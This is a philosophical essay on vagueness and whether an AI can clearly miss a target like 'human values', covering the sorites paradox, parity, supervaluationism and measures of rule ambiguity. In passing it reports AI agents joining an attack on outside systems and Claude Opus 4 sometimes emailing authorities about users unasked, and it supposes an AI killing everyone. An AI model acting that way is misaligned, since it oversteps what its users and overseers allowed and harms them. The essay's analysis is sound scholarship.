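# Can AI Clearly Miss a Vague Target? Vagueness, Borderline Cases and the Notion of Misalignment

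## The objection that a vague target cannot be missed

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with what people intend or value. A system that does not act this way is misaligned. Both terms require a target, which is whatever the system should serve or bring about. In discussions of powerful AI, the target is often as broad as "human values". Philosophers call a word vague when it has borderline cases and no apparent sharp boundary. "Human values" looks vague in this sense, so one might doubt that anything could definitely miss it. This doubt matters when people judge outcomes. For instance, those who call human extinction a failure of alignment assume that the target, though vague, is clear enough to exclude extinction.

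Laid out in steps, the objection runs:

1. Human values have no sharp boundary. No line divides the outcomes that accord with them from the outcomes that do not.
2. Nothing can determinately miss a target that has no sharp boundary.
3. So no AI is determinately misaligned.

"Determinately" here means that the matter is settled, and "indeterminate" means that it is not settled either way. The argument also depends on the assumption that being misaligned means missing human values, rather than, say, disobeying a particular instruction. It should not reassure AI developers, because if a vague target cannot be determinately missed, then presumably it cannot be determinately hit either, and no AI could be determinately aligned.

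### Where the argument comes from

Parts of this argument are easier to find than the whole. One appeared in an online discussion about whether a very intelligent AI would understand what people want. Charlie Steiner, who writes on alignment, compared people to a thermostat. A thermostat can be said to "want" the room, only its sensor, or the whole world to be at the set temperature, and its behaviour fits all three descriptions. Steiner held that a superintelligent AI would view people roughly as people view the thermostat, so working out what a person wants takes interpretation as well as facts. Another commenter disagreed, saying that people, unlike thermostats, have goals that some situations would plainly violate. The commenter added that if there were no fact about what a person wants overall, there would be no fact about whether an AI is aligned with that person, which "would mean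 there is no alignment problem."

The commenter evidently meant this as a reductio: there is an alignment problem, so there must be a fact about what people want. Steiner was not persuaded, because many combinations of goals and rationality fit the same behaviour. Someone who drives a car may want above all to survive and be bad at statistics, or may care about other things and be acting quite sensibly. Steiner still thought there was an alignment problem, and that it consists largely of choosing how to interpret people. The objection combines the commenter's conditional with Steiner's doubt that there is a fact about what people want, though neither of them holds it.

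Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, comes closer to asserting premise 1 outright. Großmann's claim C1b is that human values do not define a "unique, static" target, and three problems support it. The normative problem is deciding what the target should be when people's values differ and often conflict. The epistemic problem is finding out what people actually want and what an action will lead to. The dynamic problem is that the target changes. Views on gender, sexuality or acceptable speech that were common some decades ago may no longer be acceptable, and AI systems may themselves change the values by which people later judge them.

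Großmann does not conclude from this that no AI is misaligned. The same paper cites an attack on outside computer systems in which AI agents took part. One agent had described the exploit as "outside intended scope", and the paper repeats the verdict of METR, an independent evaluator, that the attack was a "misalignment incident". Großmann also grants that a narrow target, such as keeping an agent to a list of approved actions, can be specified and met. Großmann concludes instead that alignment cannot be verified once and for all. The step from C1b to "no AI is determinately misaligned" needs premise 2, which Großmann does not supply.

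An older argument for premise 1, from Vinding's *Is AI Alignment Possible?* (2018), is that a precise representation of the world, or even of just the morally relevant beings in it, would take far more information than a brain can hold. Nobody can therefore have precise preferences about all those beings, and each person's preferences about the ideal state of the world must be "extremely vague". Vinding also does not draw the objector's conclusion, and thinks it still makes sense to build safety rules that reflect people's coarse-grained values.

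*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 alignment papers, describes the question of what human values are as under-examined. This is weak support for premise 1, since a neglected question can have a sharp answer. But it does mean that anyone who thinks the boundary is sharp cannot cite existing work that draws it.

### Borderline cases and the heap

A borderline case is a case to which a word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the ordinary facts. The last condition excludes cases that are unclear only because someone lacks information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whom people cannot classify as obese or not obese by looking at him. His mother can calculate his body mass index. If that or some better test settles the question, people were unsure only because they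 couldn't tell by looking. If no possible inquiry would settle it, we start to suspect that the difficulty comes from the concept of obesity itself.

Vague words also appear to tolerate small changes. One more hair never seems to turn a bald man into a man who is not bald. Philosophers call this feature tolerance, and it produces the sorites paradox (from *soros*, Greek for "heap"), usually credited to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) works it with grains of wheat, roughly as follows:

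- One grain is not a heap.
- If one grain is not a heap, two grains are not.
- If two grains are not a heap, three are not.
- And so on, grain by grain, up to: if 999,999 grains are not a heap, a million are not.
- Therefore a million grains are not a heap.

If H(n) means "n grains make a heap", the argument has two premises: not H(1); and for every n, if not H(n), then not H(n + 1). Applying the second premise repeatedly leads to the conclusion that no number of grains makes a heap. The argument also works in reverse. A million grains make a heap, and removing one grain never destroys a heap, so a single grain is a heap. Since these conclusions are absurd, most philosophers who work on vagueness think some part of the reasoning is flawed, but they disagree about which part.

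A row of cases like this, from a clear yes to a clear no by steps that seem too small to matter, is a sorites series. The paradox arises only if both ends are clear. An objector who wants to establish premise 1 with a sorites series for human values would have to start with an outcome that plainly accords with those values and move, one trivial change at a time, to an outcome that plainly does not. That last outcome would be a clear miss, which the objection says is impossible. Vinding's argument about information avoids this problem because it doesn't need clear cases.

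Twilight is a borderline case between day and night, but nobody can say exactly when twilight begins either. This vagueness in the boundary between clear and borderline cases is called higher-order vagueness.

### Why everything depends on premise 2

We can grant premise 1 for the sake of argument, though epistemicists would deny it, because they hold that vague words have sharp boundaries whose location nobody can know. "Bald" and "heap" seem to be counterexamples to premise 2. Neither has a sharp boundary, yet we can say that a man with a full head of hair is determinately not bald without first finding the critical number of hairs. Likewise, one grain of wheat is determinately not a heap.

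Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, held a view similar to premise 2. Călborean's *Vagueness and Frege* traces the idea to an aside in Frege's early *Begriffsschrift* about removing beans from a heap one at a time. Frege blocks the absurd conclusion by saying that for certain collections of beans the statement "this is a heap" cannot become a judgement, because the notion of a heap is indeterminate. He later took the stricter view that a concept is fit for use in logic only if it is determinate, for every object, whether the object falls under it. Vulich discusses this demand as the "sharpness requirement". If "human values" had to meet it before anyone could use the concept, premise 2 would look reasonable.

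But the early passage is only about *certain* collections. It gives no reason to withhold judgement on the rest, and Călborean finds Frege's later exclusion of vague concepts from conceptual thought "unmotivated". Frege also wanted a language in which every step of a proof could be checked. An engineer who hopes to write human values down as a function that returns yes or no for every conceivable outcome has the same reason to demand sharp concepts, and will be disappointed. Someone judging a single outcome only needs that outcome not to be one of the doubtful ones.

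Frege compared a concept to a region, and thought that an area without clear boundaries was not a region. Ludwig Wittgenstein replied that this presumably means "we can't do anything with it", but that a blurred picture is often exactly what people need. The passage is from the *Philosophical Investigations*, and M.F.C. reprints it in *a conceptual primer*. Mount Everest is a region without a clear boundary. There is no exact millimetre at which it stops, but the summit is on the mountain and a climber on the valley floor is off it.

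A few philosophers, including Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler, both in 1979, have accepted the sorites arguments that there are no heaps, bald people, rich people or poor people. On their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, such words apply to nothing. This view does not by itself support the objection. If "misses human values" means only "does not meet them", then no outcome meets human values and every AI misses them, which is the opposite of what the objector set out to prove. To conclude that no AI misses, the objector has to treat "misses" as a separate vague word that also applies to nothing, just as "poor" and "rich" both do. But the same reasoning implies that nobody has ever been bald, so the conclusion would not be specific to AI.

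Premise 2 probably sounds plausible because "there is no fact of the matter" has two readings. The stronger reading is that, for every outcome, there is no fact about whether it accords with what people want. In that case the commenter who argued with Steiner was right, and talk of alignment would be empty. The weaker reading is that there is no such fact for some outcomes, which implies nothing about the others. Borderline cases by themselves support only the weaker reading. The commenter had already drawn this distinction in saying that some things are incompatible with a person's goals and some are required by them, while many others may be neither.

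Much the same goes for the word "unique" in C1b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes vagueness from generality, and mentions a girl who says she wants a toy and not clothes. Hundreds of different toys would do, so she has named no unique gift, but a sweater would still miss the target. A target that changes over time can also be missed, provided we say which time we mean.

### What "bald" and "heap" leave open

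The counterexamples refute premise 2 as a general principle, but they do not show that any AI could clearly miss human values, because "bald" might be the wrong comparison.

Human values might have no clear cases. People can tell a full head of hair from a bald one because they have had practice. They tend not to develop criteria for cases they have never needed to decide, so borderline cases are to be expected among unfamiliar ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One example is whether a two-headed man has been decapitated if someone cuts off one of his heads. Nearly all the outcomes that a very powerful AI might bring about could be unfamiliar and borderline in the same way. Vinding asks what human ancestors of ten million years ago would have preferred about the colonisation of space, and how well anyone could predict which dishes a person will like in twenty years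 if the ingredients have not yet been invented.

These examples show that present preferences will often fail to pick out the best option, but they are much less convincing as evidence that preferences fail to pick out the worst ones. Nobody has to wait twenty years to know that the diner will not want a plate of gravel. In another online exchange, a participant called the whole concept of a value-aligned AI "confused and ultimately incoherent". Someone replied that the participant might as well hand over all the money in their bank account. The participant thought the reply unfair, but declined and granted having preferences, probably incoherent ones, including one for keeping enough money to live on. So one person's preferences can clearly rule out an outcome even if they are incoherent. The exchange does not answer the harder question of whether "human values", taken as something that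 belongs to humanity, clearly rule out any.

The other possibility, which Vinding insists on, is that human values are inconsistent and not merely vague. Some people argue that the future population of sentient beings should ideally be zero, while others, including many classical utilitarians, argue that it should be very large. Both sides hold firm and opposing views, so this is not a borderline case, and an account of vagueness does not cover it. The dispute also bears directly on extinction, which most people would name first if asked for a clear miss, because some parties to it regard a world without sentient beings as ideal.

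Großmann argues, under the label C1a, that a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish that the system behind it was misaligned. An aligned system may do harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to do none. Suppose an AI had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, and Transformers later did society severe harm. The invention might still have been aligned, judged by what anyone knew or intended in 2000. Großmann proposes fixing the target in advance, because otherwise people can call almost any bad result "unintended" afterwards. Showing that an outcome misses the target is therefore only part of a case against the AI, and it is weak evidence if the judge chose the target after seeing the outcome.

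Someone who has to reach such a verdict would do well to take the questions in this order:

1. What is the target? Whose values are they, as of when, and did anyone settle this before the outcome was known?
2. What makes the target unclear: borderline cases, generality, conflict between people, change over time, or plain ignorance of the facts?
3. Does the target have any clear cases at all, or does the unclearness reach everywhere?
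4. Does this outcome fail the target on every admissible reading, that is, on every way of making the target precise that fits its established use? If it does, the outcome is a clear miss.
5. Can someone lead from an acceptable outcome to this one by small steps, and if so, is that any reason to withdraw the verdict?
6. If the outcome turns out to be borderline, what should people do about it?

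## Finding out what kind of unclearness the target has, and how much

To judge whether an outcome misses an unclear target, people need to know why the target is unclear. If they lack information, they can look for it. If the target has two meanings, whoever set it can say which one they meant. Neither step helps with a genuine borderline case. People tend to call all three problems "vagueness", so they may try the wrong remedy.

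### Telling the sources apart

The first step is to rule out ignorance by asking whether more facts would settle the question, as a body mass index might for the boy whom people could not classify by looking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a borderline case "relative" if more facts would settle it and "absolute" if no inquiry would. We often don't know which kind we have, so a more practical test is to stipulate the facts, telling people exactly what happened in as much detail as they ask for, and see whether they can answer. If they can, the problem was ignorance.

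A word is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning, as "bank" does. The test is to pick one meaning and see whether the case is still unclear. With a vague word like "tall", it can be. A height of 1.8 metres may be tall in one population and not in another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, specifying the population does not remove the borderline cases, because each population has members who are neither clearly tall nor clearly not. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead treats the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity, since one vague word corresponds to many more precise ones. The difference still matters in practice for someone judging outcomes, because a speaker who said "bank" can tell us which meaning they had in mind, while a speaker who said "tall" probably never had an exact height in mind.

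A target can also ask for things that nobody can deliver together. To test for inconsistency, apply each part of the target separately. If each part gives a clear verdict on the case and the verdicts conflict, the parts are at odds and nothing about the case itself need be borderline. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, found such conflicts among the written principles that the AI company Anthropic has used to train its Claude models. One principle favours the response that is "as helpful to the user as possible", and it often collides with principles about safety. The collision is local: most requests are harmless, and a response can then satisfy both. (Whether anything can miss a target that is inconsistent throughout is a further question.)

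Disagreement is easy to confuse with vagueness, because borderline cases make people disagree. To tell them apart, we can ask people how clear they find the case as well as what their verdict is. In *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, Dougherty imagines Cornelius, a one-year-old cat who is losing interest in playing with string. Two people may at first differ over whether Cornelius is a kitten, but they will soon agree that he is a borderline case. If they remain sure of opposite answers after agreeing on the facts and the meaning of the words, they disagree in substance.

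It also helps to ask the same people twice. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites an experiment in which people differed over whether an elevator is a vehicle, and some also contradicted their own earlier answers. We would not expect that from people with firm, opposed views. So the typical signs of vagueness are that competent people hesitate, change their minds or agree that the case could go either way, even when the facts are known, the meaning is fixed and only one part of the target is at issue.

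### Parity and the small-improvement test

Sometimes the target is comparative. An AI may have to bring about the better of two outcomes when neither seems better. One explanation is that the two are equally good, and the small-improvement test checks whether that can be right. The philosopher Ruth Chang explains it in *Hard Choices* with a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to you right now:

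1. The pie tastes neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. The pie with whipped cream tastes better than the pie without it.
3. The pie with whipped cream does not taste better than the sorbet.
4. So the pie and the sorbet are not equally tasty. If they were, anything tastier than the pie would be tastier than the sorbet, which step 3 denies.

Chang chose taste because you are the authority on how things taste to you, so it is hard to claim that one dessert really is better and you have failed to notice.

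When neither of two options is better and they are not equal, many philosophers conclude that they cannot be compared. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) argues that some such pairs can be. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. Suppose also that a row of sculptors runs from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi, each slightly worse in one respect than the one before. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. It is hard to believe that a slight improvement in one respect could make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart is also comparable with each sculptor back up the row, including Michelangelo. Chang calls Mozart and Michelangelo "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

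This argument closely resembles a sorites series, and Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that it illicitly relies on the vagueness of "comparable". The small-improvement test has a similar weakness. Dougherty repeats an example of two men, Alfred with 1,000 hairs spread across his head and Bert with 1,500 clustered above his ears. It seems vague which of them is balder, and giving Bert one more hair would not settle it. The test therefore gives the same result here as it does for the desserts, though few would say that baldness needs a fourth relation. The test rules out equality but does not distinguish parity from a vague comparison.

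Chang offers a second test for that. Jack has to sort Herbert, a borderline case of baldness, into a "bald" pile or a "not bald" pile, and nothing depends on the result. Jack may as well flip a coin. If Jill also flips a coin and puts Herbert in the other pile, she and Jack have no real disagreement. Suppose they then have to decide whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo. Flipping a coin seems inappropriate here, and if Jack and Jill reach different answers, they have something to argue about. Chang concludes that cases like this are not borderline cases of "more creative".

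The coin test is useful, but it is least reliable for the words that matter most here. In *Vague Value*, Dougherty (2013) holds that you may save a friend instead of a few strangers, but not instead of very many, and that the case is borderline with thirteen strangers. Few people would be content to let a coin decide whether that rescue is permissible. Chang replies that anyone who calls such cases vague must give a new account of vagueness, on which borderline cases stay open to argument. That may be so, but while an acceptable coin flip suggests that a case is probably vague, an unacceptable one leaves open whether the case involves parity or a vague moral word.

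Some philosophers, including John Broome and Ryan Wasserman, think Chang has not shown that parity is more than indeterminacy. If parity does exist, Dougherty gives a reason to distinguish it from indeterminacy. There is arguably no precise moment at which it becomes wrong to destroy a developing embryo, and this vagueness does not seem to come from two values that resist comparison. Someone assessing an outcome can often leave the dispute open, because parity is a relation between options. It matters to whether an AI chose the best outcome available, and much less to whether the outcome it chose was unacceptable.

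### A disputed case: an AI that reports its user

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4, one of its earlier models, sometimes tried to report users to the authorities when it detected something "egregiously immoral", though the company had not explicitly trained it to do this. As He and colleagues point out, one of Anthropic's principles favours the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run", and a model could take this as a reason to act against an individual user. They add that it is hard to establish that the principle caused the behaviour. Did the behaviour miss its target?

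We can apply the tests to a specific target, Anthropic's written principles, using a specific case. Suppose a user asks the model to tidy up the report of a drug trial. The files suggest that someone altered the figures to hide side effects, and the model emails the regulator without asking anyone.

Some of the unclearness comes from not knowing the facts. Perhaps the figures were corrected for a good reason, or the regulator already knew. But even if we knew that the fraud was real and that nobody else had noticed it, people would still argue about the email.

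Ambiguity accounts for more of the unclearness. "Humanity" can mean the species, and a fraudulent drug trial does not threaten the species, so on that meaning the principle gives the model no reason to write to anyone. It can also mean people in general, in which case hiding side effects is the kind of risk the principle is about. Anthropic could settle this by saying which meaning it intended.

If it meant people in general, the principle about risk would favour the email, while another principle, about being "respectful of everyone's privacy, independence", would count against it. Both principles are fairly clear here, but they conflict. Constitutional AI, the training method, makes this worse. A model criticises and revises its own answers in the light of written principles, and the procedure picks one principle at random each time. Because nothing ranks the principles, the same email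 could pass under one and fail under the next. There may be no response that meets both if they are strict demands, whereas they are consistent if they are considerations to weigh against each other, but Anthropic hasn't specified the weights.

Even with a ranking in place, people would disagree. Some think an assistant should never take a matter to someone above its user, and others think keeping quiet would make it an accomplice. Many on both sides would call the case clear, so their disagreement is substantive.

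Vagueness plays a smaller part than one might expect. "Egregiously immoral" is vague, because there are doubtful cases between a padded expense claim and a plan to poison a reservoir. But hiding side effects that could kill patients is a clear case, and people who object to the email can accept that the fraud was egregious.

To test for parity, we can compare sending the email with refusing to help and telling nobody. Suppose neither seems better overall. We then improve the email slightly by leaving out the names of junior staff who had no part in the fraud. If the improved email still does not seem better than silence, the original options were not equally good. Nobody would want Anthropic to choose between them by flipping a coin, so this may be a case of parity, subject to the doubts about that test.

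On these assumptions, most of the unclearness comes from an ambiguous word, two unranked principles, and a moral disagreement. Anthropic could remove the first two by rewriting its principles. A theory of borderline cases would not help much. A critic who said "the target is vague, so nobody can say whether the email missed it" would have misidentified the problem.

### Three theories of vagueness and three habits in AI work

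Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people who work on AI already respond to vagueness in three characteristic ways, each of which goes with a philosophical theory:

- Epistemicism goes with preference learning, in which a system observes what people do and infers what they want. Both assume that there is a fact to find.
- "Ontic incomparabilism" goes with refusal. On this theory, even complete knowledge of the universe would give no reason to say that a heap begins at one grain rather than the next. Refusal here means that people reject a system's specification as unsuitable, as some critics do with facial recognition. It has nothing to do with a chatbot declining a request.
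- "Semantic indeterminism" goes with the search for equitable outcomes, and in particular with mathematical measures of fairness. On this theory a concept is only as definite as a community's agreement about it.

The first pairing, of epistemicism with preference learning, is only half right. Dobbe and colleagues take epistemicism to imply that "acquiring more information may help reveal where the boundary actually is". If so, preference learning is a sensible response. But the best-known epistemicists say that we *cannot* find the boundary, and Dougherty reserves the name "epistemicism" for that view. An epistemicist of this kind would expect a preference learner never to find the exact point at which an outcome stops according with human values, however long it observed people. Preference learning is a remedy for ignorance, so it suits relative borderline cases, the ones that a better instrument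 would settle.

The pairing with refusal is even looser. Nobody refuses to use the word "heap" because no grain marks the boundary. People usually reject facial recognition because they think it is harmful or unjust, which is closer to saying that it clearly misses the target than that the target is indeterminate. Someone could refuse such a system whatever theory of vagueness they held. Dobbe and colleagues themselves doubt whether refusal alone can lead to a more just society.

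Fairness measures fit their theory best. "Fair" permits several precise definitions, and a developer who adopts one is doing roughly what Jack does when he settles on a cut-off for "bald". But Dobbe and colleagues illustrate semantic indeterminism with Persians and Romans who confidently draw the line between heaps and non-heaps in different places. This is a difference between two communities, and neither need be in doubt. Choosing one measure of fairness may likewise hide a disagreement about what fairness requires, and flipping a coin would not be an acceptable way to choose.

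One problem is that Dobbe and colleagues take the three categories from Chang, who used them for rival explanations of why some comparisons are hard, such as whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. The epistemicist says that one was more creative or that they were equally creative, though we may be unable to tell which. The incomparabilist says that neither was more creative and that they were not equally creative. Only the semantic indeterminist says that the comparison is vague. Chang also had a single chooser in mind, whereas Dobbe and colleagues apply parity to groups of people with different interests and different amounts of power. In a group, options may seem on a par only because factions rank them differently.

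Still, each habit works for some sources of unclearness and fails for others, and developers often pick a habit before they have diagnosed the source. For example, Anthropic could not have worked out how to rank privacy against public safety by collecting more data about what users choose.

### Measuring unclearness: the DELTA score

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for how much unclearness a text has, called DELTA (Divergence Evaluation of Linguistic Text Ambiguity). The paper uses "ambiguity" broadly, for anything that leads people to apply a text differently, so the score covers most of the sources above but doesn't distinguish between them.

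The method uses a policy, a set of cases and a group of raters. For each case, every rater answers whether the policy permits it and whether the policy prohibits it. The two answers are not always opposites. For example, the policy "students cannot use AI for their homework" doesn't prohibit a student from using AI to quiz herself on the course material, but it doesn't clearly permit this either. The method therefore averages each rater's two answers into a verdict, which is 1 for "permits and does not prohibit", 0 for the reverse, and 0.5 if the rater says that the policy does neither or both.

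Let x be the mean verdict of all the raters on one case. If we draw two verdicts at random, each positive with probability x, the chance that they conflict is 2x(1 − x). This is at most one half, so Dong and colleagues double it to get a score between 0 and 1:

d = 4x(1 − x)

The policy's DELTA score is the average of d over all the cases.

The score splits exactly into two parts. Write r for a single rater's verdict and s² for the variance of the verdicts, which is the mean of r² minus x². The mean of r(1 − r) is x minus the mean of r². Add the two and the r² terms cancel, leaving x − x², which is x(1 − x). Multiplying by four gives:

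d = 4 × (the mean of r(1 − r)) + 4s²

The first part comes from raters who are themselves undecided, since r(1 − r) is zero unless r is 0.5. The second part comes from differences between raters.

Suppose ten raters apply the policy "the assistant must respect its users' privacy" to four cases:

| Case | Verdicts | x | d | From indecision | From differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a user's medical records | All ten say prohibited | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
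| Reports a user's fraud to a regulator | Five permitted, five prohibited | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sends crash logs to the developer | Eight permitted, two prohibited | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Repeats one family member's question on a shared account | All ten undecided | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

An average of 0.66 makes the policy look very unclear, yet all ten raters agree that publishing the medical records violates it. A high average therefore does not rule out clear misses. With twenty cases, the average could be as high as 0.95 even if the raters were unanimous on one of them. Someone judging a particular outcome should look at the verdicts on that outcome rather than the average. They should check x as well as d, because d is 0 whether everyone says "permitted" or everyone says "prohibited".

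The split is informative, but it doesn't show what kind of unclearness the target has. Raters who face a borderline case may each pick a side arbitrarily, as Jack and Jill did with Herbert. Ten such raters could easily divide 5–5, and the whole score would then appear as differences between raters, even though none of them held a view worth arguing about. A verdict of 0.5 is just as hard to interpret. The rater may be torn, or may think that the policy is silent on the case or contradicts itself. To find out which, we have to ask the rater.

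Recruiting people for every policy is expensive, so Dong and colleagues also built a version in which language models invent the cases, write descriptions of the raters and simulate their verdicts. To check it, they wrote twenty university speech policies, ranging from platitudes ("the university affirms its commitment to truth") to a rule based on the American legal test for incitement. They applied these to twenty real campus controversies, using thirty human raters per policy, split evenly among Republicans, Independents and Democrats. The policy rankings from the simulated and human scores had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is moderate agreement in a single domain, but far better than the result of asking a language model how ambiguous each policy was.

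In another test, Dong and colleagues constructed ten policies that sounded vague but on which the simulated raters should agree, and ten that sounded concrete but should divide them. DELTA ranked the ten vague-sounding policies as the least ambiguous. Language models that rated the wording directly put the policies in nearly the reverse order. The set was designed to defeat direct ratings, so we can't infer from it how often such policies occur. But the test does show that wording is a poor guide to whether raters will agree. Even with a target that sounds vague, such as "human values", everyone could still reach the same verdict on many cases.

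The rankings were also fairly stable. Rankings based on only ten of the twenty campus cases and ten of the thirty simulated raters correlated at 0.87 with those from the full set. But the smaller samples came from the same pool, so this doesn't show whether the rankings would hold for different cases.

A DELTA score depends heavily on the choice of cases. Dong and colleagues want realistic cases that provoke debate, and they instruct the language model to write ones that comply with one policy while violating another. This makes sense for someone drafting a policy, who wants to find the weak spots. But the score doesn't estimate how many outcomes are borderline, because outcomes that nobody would argue about tend not to enter the test. For the same reason, Dong and colleagues say that scores are only meaningful for comparing policies on the same cases with the same raters, so a score of 0.66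 for "human values" would mean nothing by itself.

### Interpreters and executors

Two other groups have measured how differently language models apply written principles. One group, He and colleagues, uses entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of answers is. If a fraction p of interpreters say a response complies with a rule and the rest say it does not, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). For five interpreters, it is 0 if they are unanimous, about 0.72 if they split 4–1, and about 0.97 if they split 3–2. Entropy behaves much like Dong and colleagues' d, which would be 0.64 for the 4–1 split and 0.96 for the 3–2 split.

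Five language models served as the interpreters and judged responses from real chatbot conversations against 56 rules adapted from Claude's principles. For 20 of the rules, the models' judgments were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those 20, in more than 85%. One of these two rules requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is very close to "human values" as a target.

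The 85% figure needs careful interpretation, though it seems bad for anyone who hopes to judge an AI by such a target. These were ordinary conversations, and it is hard to say whether help with a cover letter indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit. The models' verdicts may have differed over what to do when a rule barely applies. The figure also counts a 4–1 split the same as a 3–2 split. All five models agreed in the other 15%, which is still a sizeable number of conversations.

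He and colleagues reduced the disagreement partly by telling every model to follow the same interpretive strategy, borrowed from the ways judges read statutes. This helped with some rules more than others. They also reworded the rules. The rule "your response must minimize overall threats to humanity" had an average entropy of 0.413 across twelve simulated interpreters. Rewording it to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" lowered the entropy to 0.033.

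In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had language models look at pairs of chatbot responses, along with the response that people had preferred, and propose principles to explain the choices. The resulting list is a "constitution". Predicting further choices from it requires what they call an executor, a way of combining the principles into a decision. One executor was a language model that read the whole list and chose a response. Another was a majority vote, in which each principle counted for one response, for the other, or for neither.

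The two executors chose the same response 73% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had picked between the two options at random. With better-written principles, agreement rose to 78%. In a separate comparison, different language models applied a single principle to the same pair of responses and agreed on which one it favoured about 73% of the time. One model run twice gave the same answer about 81% of the time, so much of the disagreement between models was due to inconsistency within a model.

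Clifford and colleagues stress that disagreement between executors "does not imply that any executor is 'wrong'". The list has no rule for combining its principles, such as privacy and public safety in the email case. The 73% is therefore mainly evidence that the principles lack weights, and only indirectly evidence about vague words. It also concerns which of two responses is better, so executors may well choose differently when both responses are perfectly good and neither comes close to missing the target.

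### When raters agree and are wrong

All three measurements record agreement, and people can agree on a mistake. Most people once classed whales as fish, and a panel of them would have produced a d of 0. Language models may also share mistakes because their developers train them on much of the same text. If the target is what people would want once they understood the consequences, an outcome could miss it even if every rater approved.

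Rewording a rule can also produce agreement by changing the target. In one case, He and colleagues replaced a rule that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty with a rule that it must not "promote or condone" them, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. A cake recipe complies with the new rule, but whether it complied with the old one is debatable. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgements need not match what the rule's author intended.

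The opposite mistake is to treat any dissent as proof that a case is borderline. If nine out of ten raters say that a policy prohibits something and the tenth says that the policy permits it, d is 0.36, compared with 0 if all ten agree. The dissenter may have spotted an interpretation that the others missed, or may have misread the question. In the human study by Dong and colleagues, 7% of participants failed at least one attention check, and the researchers had to replace them. So raters who dissent alone should be asked for a reason before anyone calls the outcome borderline because of their verdict.

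## Testing an outcome against every admissible reading

Raters can agree on a mistake, so their agreement alone does not make an outcome a clear miss. Supervaluationists instead check whether a statement has the same truth value on every admissible reading of its vague words.

### Truth on every admissible reading

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, described vagueness as a deficiency of meaning and illustrated it with an invented word for numbers. A number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. The rule leaves out 13, 14 and 15. We can complete it in several ways, such as by calling all three nice or none nice. Every completion makes 20 nice and 10 not nice, but whether 14 is nice depends on the completion.

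Fine proposed to treat "bald" and "heap" in the same way. An admissible reading draws a line through all the borderline cases, so that every statement is either true or false on that reading. Then:

- A vague statement is true if it is true on every admissible reading.
- It is false if it is false on every admissible reading.
- Otherwise it is neither, and philosophers say that it falls into a truth-value gap.

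In Fine's words, "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means". The actor Yul Brynner, for instance, is bald wherever we draw the line between bald and not bald. Keefe (2000) defends a version of supervaluationism at book length, partly because it needs almost no changes to standard logic.

One of Fine's main arguments for the theory concerns statements that combine borderline cases. Suppose a blob of colour is on the border between pink and red, and is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink", "the blob is red" and "the blob is small" are each neither true nor false. But "the blob is pink and red" is false, because wherever we draw the line between pink and red, the blob falls on only one side. "The blob is pink and small" is neither true nor false, because it is true on some readings and false on others. We therefore cannot work out the status of a combined statement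 just from the status of its parts.

Fine used the term "penumbral connections" for logical links like the one between "pink" and "red". A word's penumbra is the region of its borderline cases. These links can also hold between cases of a single word. For example, if Herbert counts as bald, so does a man with fewer hairs. Every admissible reading must respect such links, so a reading of "human values" that counts an outcome as a hit should presumably also count an otherwise identical outcome in which one fewer child falls ill.

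### Three readings and four outcomes

To apply the test to AI, take three readings of "human values":

- R1: the welfare of all who ever live.
- R2: the wishes of people now alive.
- R3: people's control over their lives.

Suppose that a powerful AI could bring about any of four outcomes:

| Outcome | R1 (welfare) | R2 (wishes) | R3 (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W: people thrive and are in charge | hit | hit | hit |
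| X: people are content, but AI decides everything | hit | hit | miss |
| Y: AI kills everyone and replaces them with more numerous happy artificial minds | hit | miss | miss |
| Z: AI kills everyone, and nothing that feels remains | miss | miss | miss |

W is a clear hit and Z is a clear miss. X and Y are borderline, because each is a hit on some readings and a miss on others.

The table relies on a few assumptions. Y is a hit on R1 only if the artificial minds are happy and their welfare outweighs what the dead have lost. Z is a miss on R1 only if the lives that people would have led were worth living. The table also assumes that all three readings are admissible, which someone could well dispute for R1. Each reading stands for a family of exact readings, since "welfare" and "control" need cut-offs too, but we can ignore this as long as none of the four outcomes is close to a cut-off.

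R1, R2 and R3 may look more like separate meanings than different places to draw a line. The same test applies either way. Fine gave ambiguous statements a parallel rule, that they are true if true on every disambiguation, and called vagueness "ambiguity on a grand and systematic scale". But the remedy changes if the target is ambiguous, because whoever set it can say that they never meant R1, which makes Y a clear miss.

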